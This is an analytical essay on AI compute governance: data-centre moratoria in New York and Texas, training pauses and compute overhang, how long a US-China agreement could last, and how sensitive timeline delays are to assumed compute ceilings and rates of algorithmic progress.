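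On 14 July, New York's governor suspended state environmental permits for one year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. According to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026), projects totalling nearly 12 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection there. But the state has hardly any large data centres now (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium earlier, but the governor vetoed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

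Texas matters more because it has about a quarter of the planned American build-out, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid on 3 August and later suspended air permits. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* reports that he tied these measures to an audit that should finish by the end of 2026. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November and takes office on 19 January, has promised to block all approvals until the legislature passes new protections. How long her freeze lasts will depend on negotiations with legislators and on her legal powers, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026).

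Even a complete halt in Texas would add little to timelines. Suppose a developer would have tripled its compute in a year but loses a quarter of the additions and can't move them elsewhere. Its compute grows 2.5x instead of 3x, a shortfall of less than a month of normal progress once growth resumes. Governments also approve sites years before they open, so a freeze in 2027 would mainly affect capacity planned for 2028 or later.

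Local limits on data centers are popular but narrow. On 3 November, voters backed tighter rules in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Several apply only to data centers above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Some temporary halts are extended, as in Edmond, Oklahoma, where the city council voted six days after the election to prolong its moratorium to June 2027 (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Developers facing a local limit can build in another town or state, which they couldn't do under a federal ban.

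### Catching up after a pause

Other proposals restrict how companies use their chips without limiting the number of chips. The AI Futures Project has suggested several for leading American developers, including a temporary pause on improving frontier models and a rule reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research.

The economist Li Gan studies rules of this kind in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually everything. Without restrictions, this takes 18 months. During that time, the laboratory devotes half its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months under any rule. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and better AI speeds up research further.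 Several of the numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgments and others are illustrative, so the results describe a scenario.

If the laboratory pauses capability research for the first 12 months, its compute quadruples in the meantime and its research capacity doubles. The capacity it has used by month t on the unrestricted path is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. After the pause it has to accumulate the same 1.83, starting from a capacity of 2, so it finishes in the month T that solves

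2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83.

With T at 23.2 months, the 12-month pause delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months, although the first milestone after the pause is a full year late. If the final milestone had been five years away, the same calculation would give a delay of half a month. Some delay remains because the laboratory still has to do the research it skipped, whereas in the simpler example a single large training run eliminates the delay.

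A regulator could preserve the full 12-month delay by continuing to restrict research after the pause. With four times as much compute, the laboratory needs only an eighth of it to follow its original path a year late. Gan considers a policy that devotes all compute to safety research for the first year and all spare compute to it afterwards. In the scenario, this reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers receive 13% less value over five years. The policy meets the model's limit on monthly risk only if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

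### Is a pause with unused chips dangerous?

Critics of pauses worry about a compute overhang, meaning a stock of chips that developers could suddenly use when the pause ends. In the three-year example, the first large run after the pause could use 125 times as much compute as the last one before it. Developers would skip the intermediate models that might have revealed problems while they were still manageable. The AI Futures Project itself warns that unused compute could cause very fast progress once an international agreement ends.

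One reply is that developers can use the time for safety work. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause near the start that moves research compute into safety work leaves a 20% probability of catastrophe, even though the laboratory then resumes at full speed. A pause at the very start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory spends less time operating each dangerous model before moving to a stronger one. But a similar pause starting after month 12.8 raises the probability. These results assume that moving to a stronger model is no riskier when it happens faster, which critics dispute.

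Limiting chip production as well is a more convincing answer, because it prevents the overhang from forming. The stock of chips would probably also grow more slowly under a halt on training alone. Anthropic uses about two thirds of its compute for research and internal work, and without new models to train it would have less reason to buy chips. If compute grew by half as many orders of magnitude per year as usual, the stock would rise 11-fold in three years instead of 125-fold, and 0.9 years of delay would remain. Gan's model leaves out this slowdown, because its compute grows at the same rate under every rule.

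The overhang objection is therefore serious for a long halt on training that doesn't limit chips, but much weaker for a hardware halt, because growth then resumes from the level where it stopped.

### How long an agreement can hold

Under Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and training would happen only in audited data centres.

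In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals would have reason to keep such an agreement. Gan keeps the earlier assumptions that compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. One country starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source of progress shrinks as the follower catches up. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to draw level.

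When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same but their chips accumulate. A country that secretly resumed research after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that resumed after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasted, the less time its rival would have to notice and respond, so deterring a secret restart would take more monitoring. In the paper's main example, cooperation is no longer worth the monitoring it requires once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

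That date, month 18.9, is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months, the date moves to month 10.9. If the trailing country has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, it can already catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and no agreement is possible at the baseline monitoring cost. Gan chose illustrative values for how much the governments value each outcome, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Still, Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long.

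The catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the agreement also froze chip stocks, and inspectors could enforce the freeze, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more. Restricting only the trailing country's hardware helps less. Halving the growth of that country's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread adds 2.9 months.

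### Evasion and better algorithms

A limit written in FLOP or megawatts gets weaker as algorithms improve. If a treaty capped training runs at a tenth of today's largest, developers could match today's models in 2.1 years if algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, or in one year if they became 10x more efficient. To hold capability constant at the 3x rate, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

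Better algorithms also make evasion easier, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. At 3x a year, that reduction is 243-fold over a five-year pause. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train at the start would take about 4×10²⁴ at the end, which 1,600 H800 chips could do in 100 days. Those chips would draw a few megawatts at most, far below the size thresholds in the American measures, and inspectors would have much more trouble finding them than a gigawatt site.

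This assumes that algorithms keep improving 3x a year during the pause, which is plausible only if research stays legal and researchers publish their results. Using the survey value for the return to experiment compute, someone working alone with 1% of a leading developer's compute would progress about a sixth as fast. An agreement that covers algorithmic research as well as chips would therefore be much harder to evade, though research is harder to monitor than chips.

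## How sensitive is the answer to the assumed ceiling?

A large error in the assumed ceiling changes the delay by only a few years if algorithms keep improving at a constant rate, but can change it by decades if their progress depends on experiment compute. The comparisons below start from the earlier worked example, in which the target is six orders of magnitude away, training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Without a ceiling, developers reach the target in 5.1 years.

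### The height of the ceiling

The table gives the delay in years under three assumptions about algorithms. In the first, algorithms improve 3x a year regardless of compute. In the second, they follow the idea-production law with b at 0.4, and experiment compute grows 3x a year until training compute reaches the ceiling, when experiment compute stops growing too. The third adds research labour that triples every year and uses the exponents from the earlier example with researchers.

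| Ceiling relative to today | Constant progress | Experiments only | Experiments and growing labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 7.5 | 564 | 15.1 |
| 10x | 5.4 | 115 | 10.6 |
| 100x | 3.3 | 21 | 6.2 |
| 1,000x | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 10,000x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so a rough estimate of the ceiling is often good enough. With constant progress, each tenfold reduction in the ceiling adds 2.1 years once the ceiling is low enough to cause a delay, so being wrong about it by a factor of two changes the estimated delay by about seven months.

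In the second column, each tenfold reduction eventually makes the wait almost five times as long. Suppose algorithms still have to improve by x orders of magnitude when compute stops. At a constant rate that takes x/a years, but on frozen experiment compute it takes

(10^(bx) − 1) / (bg) years,

where g is the continuous growth rate of algorithms when compute stops. The first expression rises in proportion to x and the second rises exponentially.

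A lower ceiling also increases x by more than the compute it removes. If the ceiling is ten times lower, algorithms have to supply one more order of magnitude. Compute also stops growing 1.4 years sooner, so algorithms make 0.7 orders of magnitude less progress at full speed. With b at 0.4, the extra 1.7 orders of magnitude multiply the wait by about 4.7.

### Why the longest delays aren't credible

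The estimate that freezing compute today would delay this target by 564 years is not credible. The law leaves out the number of researchers, so it predicts that a century into the freeze algorithms would improve by 2.5% a year, however many people or AI systems were working on them. The calculation also extrapolates to a millionfold algorithmic gain, while the data behind the 3x estimate cover a gain of about 22,000-fold.

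Adding research labour brings the figure down to 15 years and makes the dependence on the ceiling roughly logarithmic again, at about 4.4 years for each factor of ten. With a 100x ceiling, research labour has to grow about 10,000-fold after compute stops growing. Hiring people couldn't supply that much labour, so the third column describes AI researchers, which would also need chips. Whitfill and colleagues use a growth rate of 1.6x a year for OpenAI's staff. If labour instead grew at that rate after the freeze, the delay with a 100x ceiling would be about 14 years.

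Barnett's finding that about half of past innovations were possible under strict compute limits is also evidence against the longest delay estimates. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that algorithmic progress is roughly half as fast when measured at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months. If algorithms improved at that rate (1.9x a year) once compute stopped growing, the 100x ceiling would cause a delay of 7.2 years instead of 3.3. Even that rate may be optimistic, because nearly all of the measured gain at that scale came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

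A 100x ceiling would add three to seven years to AI timelines under the more reasonable assumptions, and could add 14 if AI contributes little to research.

### Plausible limits on spending and chips

Economic or physical limits are also unlikely to cause a sudden freeze. Spending would probably level off first, while chips kept improving. The next table uses spending limits from 4x to 30x and two chip limits. Price-performance improves 1.4x a year, and experiment compute grows at that rate once spending reaches its limit. Chips improve less than 100-fold before the target arrives, so any chip limit above 100x gives the same result.

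| Spending limit | Chip limit | Delay with constant progress | Delay with experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 10x | 4.1 | 34 |
| 4x | 100x or more | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 10x | 10x | 3.3 | 18 |
| 10x | 100x or more | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 30x | 10x | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 30x | 100x or more | 2.2 | 4.2 |

With constant progress, the delay varies by only two years across the plausible range of ceilings. The spending limit accounts for most of that, as in the earlier examples.

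If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, the chip limit matters much more. With a tenfold spending limit, a tenfold chip limit adds 0.4 years under constant algorithmic progress and 11 years under the idea-production law. Once developers can't spend more, they can run more experiments only if chips improve. As long as chips keep improving, algorithmic progress settles at a slower rate instead of fading towards zero. Forecasts of when chips will stop improving therefore matter more than the simple formula suggests, though these delay estimates again leave out researchers.

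### The distance to the target and the starting date

With a 100x ceiling and constant progress, each additional order of magnitude between today and the target adds 1.2 years of delay. A target less than about 2,300 times today's effective compute is reached before the ceiling has any effect.

| Distance in orders of magnitude | Delay with constant progress | Delay with experiments only |
|---|---|---|
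| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 156 |

The columns differ much less in the first two cases where the ceiling binds than in the later ones. When the target is near, algorithmic progress doesn't have time to slow down much, so forecasters who disagree about the idea-production law can still agree about the delay.

Starting a freeze a year later is equivalent to raising the ceiling fivefold. With constant progress, it shortens the delay by c/a years, or 1.5. With experiments only, the effect depends on when the freeze would otherwise have started. A freeze that starts in two years delays the target by 60 years, one that starts in three years by 18, and one that starts in four years by 4. The AI Futures Model shows the same pattern on a more believable scale, with a delay of nine years for a 2027 freeze and one year for a 2029 freeze.

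An out-of-date starting point can cause the same kind of error. Suppose a forecaster describes a ceiling as 100 times today's largest run but calculates it from Grok 4, a 2025 model. If the largest run has since grown fivefold, the ceiling is only 20 times today's largest run, and the delay is 1.5 years longer than forecast. If the forecaster also measured the distance to the target from Grok 4, the two errors cancel, because developers have moved closer to both. It's safest to measure the ceiling and the target from the same date, or to state the ceiling in FLOP.

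### The rate of algorithmic progress

With everything else unchanged, raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x a year shortens the delay caused by the 100x ceiling to half a year. At 2x a year, the delay is 7.3 years. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5x gives a delay of 2.5 years, but across their 95% confidence interval the delay ranges from zero to almost eight years.

These figures assume that the target is a fixed amount of effective compute, but it may be further away if past progress was faster. A forecaster could allow for that by keeping the unrestricted date fixed at 5.1 years and adjusting the distance to the target. The delay is then 5.2 years at 2x a year and 1.6 years at 10x. This is probably the better comparison for someone who gets their target date by extrapolating a benchmark, because the benchmark trend already includes the contribution from algorithms.

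### Uncertainty about the ceiling

Forecasters usually have a range of possible ceilings, and they can find the expected delay by averaging the delays, weighted by each ceiling's probability. Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to be 10x or 1,000x. With constant progress, the delays are 5.4 and 1.2 years, which average 3.3. That equals the delay at 100x, the midpoint in orders of magnitude. The ordinary average of the two ceilings, 505x, gives too much weight to the high one and yields a delay of only 1.8 years.

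The midpoint in orders of magnitude also gives the wrong average delay if one possible ceiling is too high to cause any delay. If ceilings of 10x and 100,000x are equally likely, the midpoint is 1,000x, which gives a delay of 1.2 years. The average delay is 2.7 years, because the 100,000x ceiling causes no delay but can't make the target arrive early to offset the delay from the 10x ceiling.

With experiments only, the first example gives delays of 115 and 2.4 years, which average 59 years. The delay at the 100x midpoint is 21 years. The delay rises faster and faster as the ceiling falls, so the worst case accounts for most of the average.

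The average then depends mostly on the least credible part of the model. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the experiments-only law and 90% to constant progress, the average delay from a freeze starting today is 63 years and the median is 7.5. The median, or the chance that the delay exceeds some number of years, would be more informative. In the example with ceilings of 10x and 1,000x, the chance of a delay longer than five years is one half under both assumptions, although the averages differ by more than 50 years.

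### Which inputs matter most

Each row of the next table changes one input. The ceiling stays at 100x except in the row that varies it. When the rate of algorithmic progress changes, b changes with it, so that the law still matches past growth.

| Input | Range | Delay with constant progress | Delay with experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 2x to 10x a year | 7.3 to 0.5 | 217 to 0.8 |
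| Distance to the target | 4 to 8 orders of magnitude | 0.8 to 5.8 | 1.3 to 156 |
| Ceiling on compute | 10x to 1,000x | 5.4 to 1.2 | 115 to 2.4 |
| Growth of training compute | 4x to 6x a year | 2.8 to 3.6 | 17 to 25 |
| b, how fast ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 | No effect | 13 to 390 |

The ranking of the inputs depends partly on the range used for each. The range for compute growth is a measured confidence interval, the range for b comes from METR's timelines model, and the others are judgements. Still, the ceiling is not the most important input in either column. Whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute also ranks near the top, since switching between the columns changes the baseline from 3.3 to 21 years.

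#### Published rankings

Other models give a similar order of importance, though none was designed to test ceilings. In METR's simplified model, which forecasts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development, the two most important parameters are b and the speed of automation, which is how much of the work AI takes over for each gain in effective compute. The model's range for this speed implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold gain in effective compute, so uncertainty about the speed is also uncertainty about the distance to the target.

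With b at 0.9, the METR model's median moves only from 2032 to 2034. In the last row of the table, a similar value of b adds centuries. The METR model includes human and AI labour, and its compute never stops growing, so ideas getting harder to find has much less effect.

In the METR model, the division of research between labour and compute also hardly matters, because both grow quickly. That wouldn't hold under a hardware ceiling, which stops compute growth. The analysis uses a single compute path, in which compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and gradually more slowly until 2058. It therefore can't show how much the ceiling matters compared with the other inputs.

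The most important choice in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is how time horizons will grow. Under Kokotajlo's parameters, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Replacing this with a steady exponential trend delays the Automated Coder milestone by five years, to 2034, although the milestone arrives in 2030 if time horizons double every four months. METR says the parameter behind this choice can move the milestone from 2028 to 2049.

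Hardware assumptions had smaller effects when the AI Futures Project replaced its older model. Projecting slower growth in compute and staff added about a year to its timeline, and including experiment compute added another. Assuming a weaker effect from early research automation added about two years. These changes slow the growth in compute but don't stop it, so they probably understate the effect of a hard ceiling.

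The delay from a given ceiling also depends on when the milestone would arrive without one. If progress is constant and the ceiling binds, each year that a forecaster adds to the unrestricted date adds 1.5 years to the delay. If that date is five years later, the delay grows by about seven years, in addition to those five. Forecasters with long timelines should therefore expect a given ceiling to cause much more delay than those with short ones.

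Whitfill and colleagues found that assuming diminishing returns to compute changed their forecast far more than adding human researchers did. They describe the delays in their main forecast as a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

Forecasters can also revise their timelines by about as much as a moderate error in the ceiling would shift them. In one quarter, the AI Futures Project moved Lifland's median for Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. Under constant progress, a fivefold change in the ceiling would also shift the date by a year and a half.

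### What can be measured now

The best-measured inputs have the least effect on the delay. Varying growth in training compute across Epoch AI's interval changes the delay by less than a year under constant progress. Data centres under construction also give some indication of how much compute will be available over the next two years, because gigawatt-scale sites take about 2.1 years to build. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Most of the ceilings considered here would bind later than construction plans can show.

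Algorithmic progress is measurable in principle, and better data on it would narrow the range of answers most. At small scale, developers can measure it by training an old model again. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's text-prediction performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. At that rate, the 100x ceiling causes a delay of 4.4 years. But progress may be faster for the largest models, and measuring it there would require developers to publish their training compute. Measurements at several scales would show how much of the progress depends on growing compute.

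The return to experiment compute is harder to measure. A developer could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. Using AI agents instead of human researchers would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Judging whether AI labour could replace missing experiments also requires knowing how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this.

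The distance to the target will probably stay uncertain longest. METR's note suggests estimating how quickly automation advances by repeating studies of how much AI speeds up research, or by giving people older models for work they now do with newer ones. Either method would show how much automation each gain in effective compute has brought so far. But the last part of the work could be harder to automate than the first.
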